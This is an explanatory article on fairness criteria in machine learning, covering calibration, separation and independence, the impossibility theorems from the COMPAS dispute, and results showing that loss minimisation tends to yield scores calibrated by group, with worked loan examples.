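# Whether fairness constraints cost accuracy in machine learning

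## What do fairness and accuracy mean in this dispute?

A fairness constraint is a requirement that some statistic of a model's output be equal, or nearly equal, across groups of people, such as men and women. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use models to score people, and researchers have proposed dozens of such constraints for them. The dispute is about whether these constraints make predictions less accurate. Developers normally train a model only to predict as well as possible. If adding a constraint makes a lender's model less accurate, the lender may lose money through defaults or turn away good applicants. There is little reason to leave out a constraint that doesn't make predictions worse.

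Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, hold that one fairness criterion, which they call predictive parity, can come as a by-product of ordinary training, and that every criterion incompatible with it must reduce accuracy. If they are right, a developer can tell which fairness rules will reduce accuracy before collecting any data, and a regulator who requires predictive parity will probably change very little in practice. These conclusions depend on what "accuracy" and "predictive parity" mean, and both terms have more than one meaning in this literature.

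### From records to decisions

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) lay out the usual set-up in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. Each person in a population has features X (the organisation's data on them, such as income and credit history), belongs to a group A, and has an outcome Y, which is 1 if the event of interest happens and 0 if it does not. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. The features may or may not include A. Leaving A out often does little to hide group membership, because many features that are each weakly correlated with it can together reveal it almost perfectly.

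The model turns X into a score S between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability of the outcome. The decision is yes if the score is above a threshold and no otherwise. Some systems only produce the score and give it to a judge or a doctor, which is one reason to distinguish scores from decisions.

Consider two groups of 1,000 people, Blue and Green, who apply for loans. The outcome is repayment. The features sort everyone into four kinds of record, with these chances of repaying:

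| True probability of repaying | Blue people | of whom repay | Green people | of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 630 | 1,000 | 370 |

The base rates of repayment are 63% for Blue and 37% for Green. "True probability" here means a frequency. Among the people in the third row, whose records look alike, 60% repay, but the lender can't tell from the records which ones will. If the model is as good as the records allow, each person's score is their true probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender then accepts everyone at 0.6 and 0.9. Of the 700 Blue people it accepts, 540 repay, and of the 300 it refuses, 210 would have defaulted, so 750 decisions are correct. For Green, 210 acceptances and 540 refusals are correct, which again makes 750. The lender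 therefore makes the correct decision for 75% of each group.

### Low loss and correct decisions

That 75% measures accuracy as the share of correct decisions. Training algorithms usually use a different measure, called a loss, which is a penalty that depends on the score and the actual outcome. Squared loss is (S − Y)², so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the person repays and 0.81 if not. Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Both are proper losses, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the score equals the true probability.

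Unconstrained learning, also known as empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data from some class of models, with no condition about groups. Its ideal result is the Bayes-optimal score, which is the true probability of the outcome given all the recorded features. No score can do better on average. The Bayes-optimal score is mostly theoretical, because with many features no finite sample contains every combination, but it is still a useful benchmark. The excess risk of a score is its expected loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal score.

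Even the Bayes-optimal score has some loss, because people with identical records later act differently. In the example, its expected squared loss is 0.165 in both groups. Two worse scores show how much the two measures of accuracy can differ. The first gives everyone their group's base rate, which is 0.63 for Blue and 0.37 for Green. The second gives 1 to everyone whose Bayes-optimal score is 0.6 or 0.9, and 0 to everyone else.

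| Score | Expected squared loss | Correct decisions at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.165 | 75% |
| Base rate of the person's group | 0.233 | 63% |
| All or nothing (1 or 0) | 0.250 | 75% |

The base-rate score has a lower squared loss than the all-or-nothing score, but its rate of correct decisions is twelve points worse. The all-or-nothing score leads to exactly the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal score, but its probabilities are overconfident, and only squared loss penalizes that. Evidence that a constraint leaves the loss unchanged is therefore not direct evidence about its effect on decisions, and vice versa.

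Decision-makers do not always want to maximise the share of correct decisions. Barocas and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts no traffic death will be right about almost everyone but useless for judging risk. Maximising correct decisions, as the threshold of 0.5 does, means counting the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. In their lending illustration, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so the lender should accept only people whose chance of repaying exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. In the example, that means accepting only the people at 0.9, which results in fewer correct decisions than using the threshold of 0.5.

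### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The dozens of fairness criteria for groups mostly descend from three, and each can apply either to the score or to the decision.

Independence requires that the score (or decision) not depend on group. For decisions, this means equal selection rates, which many authors call demographic parity or statistical parity. The lender in the example fails this test because it accepts 70% of Blue and 30% of Green. A looser version requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's, and some authors link it to the "80 percent rule" that comes up in American law on disparate impact. The ratio here is 43%. Critics commonly object that even a perfect predictor fails independence whenever base rates differ. A lender can also satisfy it in bad faith, by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

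Separation asks for less. Among people with the same outcome, the score or decision must not depend on group:

P(S = s | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a.

For decisions, this comes down to two rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who get a yes, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it who get a yes. Separation, or equalised odds, requires both to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match. The motive is a concern about who bears the cost of mistakes. (Readers should check which way round "positive" runs. In lending a false positive is an undeserved loan, whereas in criminal justice, where the outcome is usually a new arrest, it is undeserved suspicion.)

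Sufficiency conditions the other way. Once the score is known, group membership must say nothing more about the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same for every group a.

Calibration by group adds that this common value must be s itself, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 in any group have the outcome. It differs from sufficiency only in how the scores are labelled. If the lender in the example printed its scores as 10, 20, 30 and 40, they would satisfy sufficiency but not calibration, and relabelling them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would make them calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration is appealing: if a score of 0.6 meant different things for Blue and Green, anyone using it would have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group.

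The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, studying whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test was biased against Black students, considered a test fair if, in a linear model, adding group membership to the test score did not improve the prediction of the outcome. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated such fairness criteria as conditions on correlations and showed that they conflict with one another.

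The loan example is calibrated by group by construction, since the score is the true probability. What happens to the decisions is another matter:

| At a threshold of 0.5 | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| False positive rate | 43.2% | 14.3% |
| Success rate among the selected | 77.1% | 70.0% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 75% |

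A Green person who would repay has a 43% chance of refusal, compared with 14% for a Blue person who would repay. The bottom row doesn't show this difference. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list equal overall accuracy as a fairness notion but warn that combining the two kinds of mistake is very often misleading. Here, Blue's mistakes are mostly undeserved loans and Green's are mostly undeserved refusals, but the totals happen to match.

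### Two uses of "predictive parity"

The terms in the fourth row of the table can mislead. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field, and "predictive parity" is an example. Two surveys define it differently. Tang and colleagues define it as sufficiency, which requires the outcome to be independent of group given the prediction. Makhlouf and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean an equal success rate among the people selected, with no condition on the people refused. Tang and colleagues also give "no disparate mistreatment" as another name for predictive parity, while Makhlouf and colleagues give "disparate mistreatment" as a name for equalised odds, the opposing criterion in this dispute.

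The choice of definition changes the answer in the example. The lender's score satisfies sufficiency exactly, but its decisions have unequal success rates: 77.1% of the Blue people it accepts repay, compared with only 70.0% of the Green. The gap arises because a larger share of the accepted Blue people score 0.9 and a larger share of the accepted Green people score 0.6, while the decision treats both scores as a yes. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) made the general point that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because scores can be distributed differently in the two groups. So the claim that ordinary training produces predictive parity without an added constraint could be true of scores and false of the decisions people experience. The safer terms are "sufficiency" for the property of the score and "predictive parity of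 decisions" for the equal success rate.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a score satisfies both sufficiency and separation, and suppose that every score value occurs, in each group, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. Then the base rates must be equal. The proof takes one application of Bayes' rule, written in odds. Within group a,

P(Y=1 | s, a) / P(Y=0 | s, a) = [P(s | Y=1, a) / P(s | Y=0, a)] × [P(Y=1 | a) / P(Y=0 | a)].

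Sufficiency makes the left-hand side equal for both groups, and separation makes the first bracket equal. If both hold, the second bracket, the odds form of the base rate, must also be equal. Because Blue and Green have different base rates, no informative but imperfect score of this kind can satisfy both criteria for them, however it is trained.

Perfect prediction is an exception. If everyone who will repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, no one who will repay has the same score as someone who won't. The odds of repayment at each score are then zero or infinite, so the equation no longer links the base rates, and both criteria hold whatever those rates are.

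Kleinberg and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which separation need only hold on average. They ask that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people without it. Their argument is almost bookkeeping. In a calibrated group with base rate p, the average score must itself be p. Write x for the average score of people without the outcome and y for that of people with it, so that

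(1 − p)x + py = p.

For each group, this equation is a straight line in x and y that passes through x = 0, y = 1, the point of perfect prediction. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at that point. In the loan example, the averages are x = 0.45 and y = 0.74 for Blue, and x = 0.26 and y = 0.55 for Green. The theorem also has an approximate form. A model can come close to satisfying all the conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software because the argument does not depend on how the scores were produced.

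Independence also conflicts with sufficiency when base rates differ between groups. The average of a calibrated score within a group is that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different score distributions. The same is true of any score that satisfies sufficiency, because it can be relabelled to make it calibrated. Independence also conflicts with separation for yes-or-no outcomes. If both groups had the same true and false positive rates, the group with the larger share of people who repay would have a higher acceptance rate, unless the decision had no connection with repayment.

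Chouldechova reached a parallel result for decisions by a different route. Let p be the base rate, PPV the success rate among the selected, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. Counting the people in each cell gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes an exception for rules that never produce a false positive. The result requires only predictive parity of decisions, which is a weaker condition than sufficiency.

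These theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that grades criminal defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a high-risk grade, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk grade. Northpointe answered that people graded high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups, and a team of academics answered that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova, working from ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants, found that both sides had their facts roughly right. In those data, 51% of Black defendants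 and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the identity above, this difference makes the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one even if PPV and FNR are equal. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widens the gap further. Both reoffending rates are probably too high, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had inflated the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's complaint still holds after the correction.

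### What the theorems leave open

The fairness criteria conflict only when they apply to the same object. A score can satisfy sufficiency while the decision based on it satisfies separation. For example, a lender can keep a calibrated score and still equalise error rates by setting different thresholds for the two groups, with some randomisation where needed. Whether this is lawful or wise, and how much accuracy it loses, are separate questions.

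The conflict also weakens when the outcome has more than two values. Benger and Ligett give a counterexample in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person tosses three coins, which are fair in the first group and land heads a quarter of the time in the second. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, regardless of group. Sufficiency holds too, because among people with the same number of heads, every possible sequence is equally likely in both groups. Both conditions are met even though the groups have different outcomes on average and the prediction is far from perfect. The example is contrived, and it does not resolve the conflict for yes-or-no outcomes like repayment.

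Their treatment of partial fairness is more useful in practice. They measure how far a predictor departs from each criterion with a family of quantities that includes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. When group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide, the best attainable combinations of separation and sufficiency form a convex curve. Giving up a little sufficiency may then improve separation by a relatively large amount, so a developer need not abandon one criterion for the other.

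Kleinberg's theorem and Chouldechova's identity establish which fairness criteria can hold together, but they don't show that a criterion that conflicts with sufficiency reduces accuracy. The base-rate score from earlier, 0.63 for every Blue person and 0.37 for every Green one, is perfectly calibrated by group but predicts poorly, so sufficiency alone doesn't show that a model is good. To connect sufficiency to accuracy, we need to show that good prediction leads to sufficiency. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that a score with small excess risk must be close to calibrated by group.

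## Why does ordinary training tend to give scores that are calibrated by group?

Miscalibration is a form of prediction error, and training reduces prediction error. Suppose that Green people with a score of 0.6 actually repay 70% of the time. Raising their scores to 0.7 would lower the average loss, so a score with the lowest possible loss can't be miscalibrated in this way. Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, though, and some have no way of raising Green scores separately. Liu and colleagues work out how far from calibrated a score can be when its loss is close to the minimum.

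### Two gaps and a bound

They measure the departure from calibration and the departure from sufficiency with two averages. The calibration gap is the average difference between a person's score S and the outcome rate among people with the same score in the same group:

calibration gap = E | S − P(Y = 1 | S, A) |

The sufficiency gap compares that outcome rate with the rate among everyone who has the score, regardless of group:

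sufficiency gap = E | P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, A) |

Either average can also run over the members of a single group.

The two gaps are very different for the lender's all-or-nothing score. Among people who score 1, 77% of Blue and 70% of Green repay. Among people who score 0, 30% of Blue and 23% of Green do. The calibration gap is 0.25 because scores of 1 and 0 are far too extreme in both groups. They are too extreme by similar amounts in each group, so the sufficiency gap is only 0.03.

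The Bayes-optimal score has neither gap. Liu and colleagues define it as the true probability given both the features X and the group A, even when the model under study doesn't use A. Suppose some Green people have a Bayes-optimal score of 0.6. Their records may differ, but each of them has a 60% chance of repaying, so 60% is also the group's repayment rate at that score. The same is true for every score and every group. A coarser score can also be calibrated by group if a lender sorts people into any set of classes and gives each person the repayment rate of their own group within their class. The base-rate score is the extreme case, with everyone in one class.

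The main theorem covers any score, whatever procedure produced it:

each gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ)

For a single group, the bound depends on the group's share of the population:

each gap within the group ≤ 2 √(excess risk / (κ × share))

The constant κ describes how sharply the loss rises as a score moves away from the true probability. For squared loss it is 1.

With squared loss, an excess risk of 0.0001 limits both gaps to 0.04 overall, and to 0.063 in a group with 10% of the population. An excess risk of 0.01 limits them only to 0.4 overall, which is almost useless because even the all-or-nothing score has a calibration gap of just 0.25. In the loan example, a lender that ignored the records and used only base rates would have an excess risk of 0.068, so 0.01 is not large.

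### The proof for squared loss

Write p for a person's Bayes-optimal score. For people with the same features and group, the expected squared loss of a score S is

E(S − Y)² = (S − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is the loss of the Bayes-optimal score, so excess risk is the mean of (S − p)², the squared difference between the score and the true probability.

Now put people into cells, so that everyone in a cell has the same score and the same group. The outcome rate in a cell is the average of p over its members. The cell's calibration error is the difference between S and that average, which is the same as the average of the individual differences S − p. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so averaging within cells can only shrink the mean squared distance. Finally, a mean absolute distance is at most the square root of the mean squared distance. Hence

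calibration gap ≤ √(excess risk).

The shrinkage occurs because errors within a cell can cancel. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.5 to everyone whose true probability is 0.4 or 0.6. The score is then wrong by 0.1 for half of each group, and the excess risk is 0.005. But among people with that score, 52% of the Blue group and 48% of the Green group repay, so the calibration gap is only 0.01, while the square root of the excess risk is 0.07.

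The constant in this proof is 1, as it is in the paper's proof for the overall calibration gap. The sufficiency gap has the same limit, because P(Y = 1 | S) has the smallest mean squared distance to the outcome rates in the cells of any function of the score, including S itself. For one group, it is enough to divide the excess risk by the group's share of the people, because no group can account for more than the total squared error. The paper's appendix derives a constant of 4 for the sufficiency gap of a single group, while the theorem states 2, but the discrepancy doesn't matter because 1 is enough. With a constant of 1, the limits in the numerical example fall from 0.04 to 0.01, from 0.063 to 0.032, and from 0.4 to 0.1.

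For other losses, the proof must also show that excess risk is at least κ times the mean squared distance. With logarithmic loss, excess risk is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least 2(S − p)² for yes-or-no outcomes when the logarithms are natural, so κ is 2. Liu and colleagues give 2/log 2, about 2.89, which is correct for logarithms to base 2. Using it with natural logarithms makes the bound about 17% too small. For example, when excess risk is 0.0001, the published theorem limits the gaps to 0.028 with κ = 2, but to 0.024 with κ = 2.89.

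The proof doesn't require the developer to list the groups in advance. If the features determine group membership, the Bayes-optimal score is the same whichever attribute defines the groups, so a single score with low excess risk is close to calibrated by sex, by race and by age band at once. This is why Liu and colleagues call calibration by group a "byproduct" of unconstrained learning. The same low excess risk makes a score deviate from separation and independence when base rates differ. The theorem can't establish that a particular model is calibrated, because calculating excess risk requires the lowest possible loss for a real population, which nobody knows. To find out, a developer has to check the model's scores against outcomes.

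### Three sources of excess risk

The theorem is useful only if excess risk can be made small. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split this risk into three parts.

The first part is estimation error, the difference between the trained model and the best model in its class, which tends to zero as the training sample grows. The second is the difference between the best model in the class and the best possible score based on X. It is large when the class is too simple, as when a linear model has to represent a curved relationship, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. The third is the loss from not having the group information. Among people with identical features, the true probability may still differ by group, and the third part is the average variance of that probability across groups.

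In the loan example, the third part is zero because Blue and Green people with the same record have the same chance of repaying. A lender that deletes the group column therefore loses no accuracy, and its scores stay calibrated by group.

Ordinary training can fail to give scores that are calibrated by group. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical features, but 60% of one group repay and only 40% of the other. The best a group-blind model (one that doesn't use A) can do is give everyone a score of 0.5. This is too low by 0.1 for the first group and too high by 0.1 for the second, so the calibration gap and the sufficiency gap are both 0.1. The excess risk is 0.01, and its square root is also 0.1, so the constant of 1 in the proof can't be reduced. Even unlimited data and the most flexible model class wouldn't reduce the gap for a group-blind model.

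Liu and colleagues also show that the sufficiency gap of the best group-blind score is at most √(2 ln 2 × I(Y; A | X)). Here I(Y; A | X) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that group membership adds about the outcome once the features are known. In the two-group case this information is 0.029 bits, so the bound is 0.20, twice the actual gap.

Features correlated with group membership reduce the calibration gap. If the same example also includes a feature, such as neighbourhood, that matches group membership for 90% of each group, the best group-blind scores become 0.58 and 0.42, and the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.036. Such proxies keep the scores close to calibrated here, though critics often object to them because they let a model infer group membership after the developer has removed it. The remaining error is largest for people whose neighbourhood is typical of the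 other group. For example, a member of the low-repayment group who lives in the high-repayment neighbourhood gets a score of 0.58 when the true rate is 0.4.

### Group-blind models in medicine, justice and lending

The third part of excess risk is sometimes large in practice. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compares two versions of a model that American clinicians use to decide how often to screen women. With race and ethnicity included, predicted cases matched observed cases for both Asian and Black women. Without them, the model predicted 128 cases for every 100 that occurred among Asian women, and 61 for every 100 among Black women. The full model classified 75% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as being at intermediate or high risk, while the model without race and ethnicity classified 48% of them that way.

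*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) reports a similar pattern. A race-blind model underestimated the risk of diabetes for minority patients. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, it would have missed some Asian American patients at relatively high risk while recommending screening for some white patients at low risk. A model that included race and ethnicity was largely calibrated, but the average benefit was small, about $1.50 per person if a screening test costs $100. A model can be clearly miscalibrated for some groups without losing much on average, which is consistent with the square root in the theorem.

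In criminal justice, a similar problem arises with sex instead of race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that gender-blind tools for predicting reoffending tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men, and that adding group membership to the model typically corrects such errors. It also notes that this correction may be illegal or politically unacceptable, and that using race in medicine could reinforce harmful beliefs about inherent differences.

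Miscalibration doesn't always disadvantage the minority group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, the auditors trained their own race- and gender-blind model on the lender's features. It underestimated the chance of default for Black borrowers, which makes approval easier for them. The auditors add that blind models need not be miscalibrated, and *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* provides an example. Its models of admission from the emergency department were generally well calibrated across racial groups with or without race as an input, and overall accuracy was 76.75% either way. Presumably the other inputs already contained most of what race could add about the probability of admission.

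These cases complicate the idea that calibration by group comes automatically with ordinary training. A ban on using group membership is itself a constraint, so training a group-blind model is unconstrained only in a limited sense. Where the ban removes useful information, it reduces both accuracy and calibration, and ordinary training on the remaining features can't restore either.

### Why the square root can't be removed

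A bound proportional to excess risk would be much stronger, since an excess risk of 0.0001 would then mean a gap of about 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Random error in estimating a rate shows why we can't expect such a bound. A lender that estimates a repayment rate of 50% from 100 past customers will typically be off by about 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to its squared loss. With 400 customers, the typical error is 0.025 and the added loss is about 0.0006. Four times as much data cuts the excess risk to a quarter but the calibration error only to a half.

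Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen to a model trained in the ordinary way. In their construction, features are points spread evenly around a circle, and the probability of the outcome rises steadily in one direction, from 1/4 on one side to 3/4 on the other. A line through the centre divides the population into groups. The model class consists of linear scores and includes the true one, so all the error comes from estimating that direction from n examples.

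If the estimated direction is slightly wrong, scores are too high on one side of it and too low on the other. When the boundary between the groups lies along the estimated direction, one group gets all the overestimates and the other all the underestimates, so the errors don't cancel within either group. The sufficiency gap is then about 90% of the square root of the excess risk. More generally, when the groups are divided at random, there is a fixed chance that the gap is at least of order 1/√n while the excess risk is at most of order 1/n.

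The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm that produces a linear score in this setting, including one designed to achieve calibration. So in the worst case a developer who adds a calibration constraint can't do substantially better than one who only minimises the loss. A second construction shows that the gap can indeed be larger for smaller groups. If a group's share is q, the gap can be of order 1/√(qn), where qn is the number of the group's members in the training data. The gap can therefore be large for a group with few members, even when the whole dataset is large. A score could be wrong by 0.1 for every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and add only 0.0001 to the overall squared loss.

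### Calibration errors as missed improvements

Another objection to using this theorem to explain how real models behave is that it requires a model whose loss is close to that of the true probabilities. Few people expect this of a model that predicts loan defaults or reoffending. A different argument avoids this requirement and depends only on whether a simple correction would improve the model.

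Choose a group, and if desired a range of scores within it. Let c be 1 for the people in this set and 0 for everyone else, and let b be the average of c(Y − S) over the whole population. If b isn't zero, the scores in the set are too low or too high on average. Add b to each of them, replacing any result below 0 or above 1 with the nearer limit. Before that replacement, the new squared loss is

E(Y − S − bc)² = E(Y − S)² − 2b² + b²E(c²),

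which is lower than the old loss by at least b², because E(c²) is at most 1. Moving scores back into the range from 0 to 1 can only help. It follows that if no correction of this kind can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, then b is at most 0.01 for every set considered.

In the earlier example, where everyone in both groups scores 0.5, the first group's scores are too low by 0.1. Since that group is half the population, b is 0.05, and the loss is guaranteed to fall by at least 0.0025. Adding the full 0.1 to the group's scores would lower the loss by 0.005. Either correction requires a model that can distinguish the groups.

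Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, built an algorithm out of such corrections. They were concerned that calibration for a few large groups still permits discrimination, since a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average score and so refuse loans to its most reliable members. They proposed multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap and can be any sets that a given family of simple computations can pick out from the data, such as combinations of four attributes. The algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more errors. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process has to stop.

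Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little because the corrections improve the scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of existing predictors, some predictor is multicalibrated to within α and has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best one in the set. This guarantee is informative only when α is small. At α = 0.01, it allows the error to rise by almost 0.06, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of using the records in the loan example. Searching for errors to correct can also be slow, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

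This shows that a multicalibrated model exists and that an algorithm designed for the purpose can find one. But ordinary training chooses the best model from a fixed class, and the corrected model may not be in that class.

Logistic regression, a standard method that passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, can be miscalibrated even when its loss is as low as possible. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature x. Half the population has the outcome, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and the other half doesn't, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve can't match these steps, so the logistic model with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. A logistic model that gives everyone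 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but training doesn't produce it because its loss is higher.

"When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?" proves that, for squared loss, a model is close to calibrated overall exactly when no gentle adjustment of its scores would lower the loss much. If the largest possible improvement is g, the calibration error, measured in a way that doesn't depend on how the scores are binned, lies between g/2 and √g. Decision trees easily meet this condition. A tree sorts people into leaves and gives each leaf a score, so adjusting the scores only relabels the leaves and produces another tree of the same size. Deep neural networks may meet it because a few extra layers can carry out the adjustment. The improvement has to be measured on new data, because a network that has memorised its training set may leave no room for improvement on that set and still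 be miscalibrated for everyone else.

### What the theorem on neural networks assumes

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from overall calibration to groups in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They consider a network with n nodes (the units that make up a network) and all the groups that a smaller network with k nodes can identify. If the scores are wrong for one of these groups, a network with n + k + 2 nodes can correct them, using n nodes to compute the original score, k to identify the people whose scores need correcting, and 2 to keep the result between 0 and 1.

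The corrected network is larger than the original, so the original could still be the best of its size, but this can't happen at many sizes. The best achievable loss never rises as networks grow and always lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by more than α only a limited number of times. Błasiok and colleagues conclude that, at all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes, every network whose loss is within ε of the best for its size has calibration errors b no larger than √(α + ε).

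If a 100-node network can recognise the groups and the trained network is perfectly optimised (ε = 0), b is at most 0.1 for all network sizes except up to 10,200 "unlucky" ones. Since b is an average over the whole population, the guarantee is weaker for small groups. To rule out an error of more than 0.1 in a group with 1% of the people, b must be at most 0.001, and the number of possible unlucky sizes rises to 102 million. A small penalty on the number of nodes removes the unlucky sizes, because a larger network then improves the training objective only if it reduces the loss by more than the added penalty.

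Unlike the bound based on excess risk, the theorem can apply even when the network's scores are far from the true probabilities. It does assume that training comes close to the lowest expected loss of any network of the given size, as if data and computing power were unlimited. In practice, networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, and the theorem doesn't establish that this method gets close enough. The groups must also be recognisable from the features, so the problem of group-blind models remains. The paper explicitly warns against reading its result as proof that fairness comes for free.

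Later work replaces parts of this ideal with conditions closer to ordinary practice. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves bounds on calibration error for models trained on finite samples with a common penalty on large weights. The bounds depend on the strength of the penalty, how close training came to the optimum, and how flexible the model class is. The strongest results require the class to still contain the model after an adjustment to its scores. The paper shows that one type of model meets this condition with a single input but not with several, where a weaker guarantee applies. The guarantees also cover only calibration over the whole population, where opposite errors in two groups can cancel out.

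Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) address groups using standard software in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. They take a trained model and fit a collection of small decision trees to its remaining errors, using the model's score and each person's group memberships as inputs. If a second round of fitting would lower the squared loss by no more than ε, the multicalibration error is at most √ε, plus an allowance for rounding the scores. Fitting the trees still only minimises a loss, but the developer must choose to add this step and supply the list of groups. Jin and colleagues included it because, in their experiments, ordinary training alone often failed to produce multicalibration.

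## Do trained models turn out calibrated by group in practice?

Liu and colleagues tested their theorem by fitting logistic regressions to two datasets. They used the Adult data, which cover 48,842 people with 14 demographic features each, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute, which cover 7,214 people with 7 features each, to predict who reoffends within two years. The scores in both datasets were fairly close to calibrated for the groups the researchers examined.

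For the Adult data, they trained a model on 80% of the people, divided people into tenths by score, and compared the groups' shares of high earners within each tenth. With sex and race among the inputs, the scores were calibrated for both. Without the group variable, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth. The intervals also overlapped in most or all tenths for groups defined by age, education, type of employer or weekly hours, and for combinations of race and sex.

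Part of this follows from how logistic regression works. If training minimises logarithmic loss with no penalty on large weights, then multiplying each error Y − S by the value of any one input and adding up the results over the training data gives zero. Suppose one input is 1 for women and 0 for men. The errors for women then add up to zero, so women's average score equals the share of women who earn more than $50,000. The model could still score women too high at the top of the range and too low at the bottom, but the plots suggest that it mostly didn't do so on the Adult data.

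Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, though. A fifth of the Adult data is about 9,770 people, or 977 in each tenth. If a group makes up 10% of those 977, or 98 people, the interval around an observed rate of 50% extends ten points either way. For the other 879 people it extends about three points, so the two observed rates could differ by almost 13 points and the intervals would still overlap.

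Liu and colleagues' second set of experiments is more informative. Nobody knows the excess risk of a real model, so they varied things that ought to change it and measured the sufficiency gap on new data, averaging over ten random training sets. With more training examples, both the loss and the gap fell, and for race the gap fell towards zero. Removing features or penalizing the weights more strongly raised both. The separation gap did not shrink as the training set grew.

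### Measuring calibration in small groups

Later studies mostly report a single number instead of plots. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the calibration gap by sorting scores into bins, typically ten of width 0.1, and comparing each bin's average score with its outcome rate. A newer variant, smooth ECE (smECE), weights nearby scores gradually instead of binning them, so the result doesn't depend on where the bin edges fall. When there are many groups, researchers usually compute the error for each one and report the largest.

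These measures tend to be too high in small samples. The lender's scores for Green applicants are perfectly calibrated, so their true error is zero. But an auditor who sampled Green applicants in the proportions of the loan table and used the four score levels as bins would on average measure an ECE of 0.02 with 1,000 applicants, 0.06 with 100, and 0.14 with 20. Reporting the worst of many groups increases this bias, because the maximum tends to come from a group with an unlucky sample. Bins can also hide real errors, since overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel.

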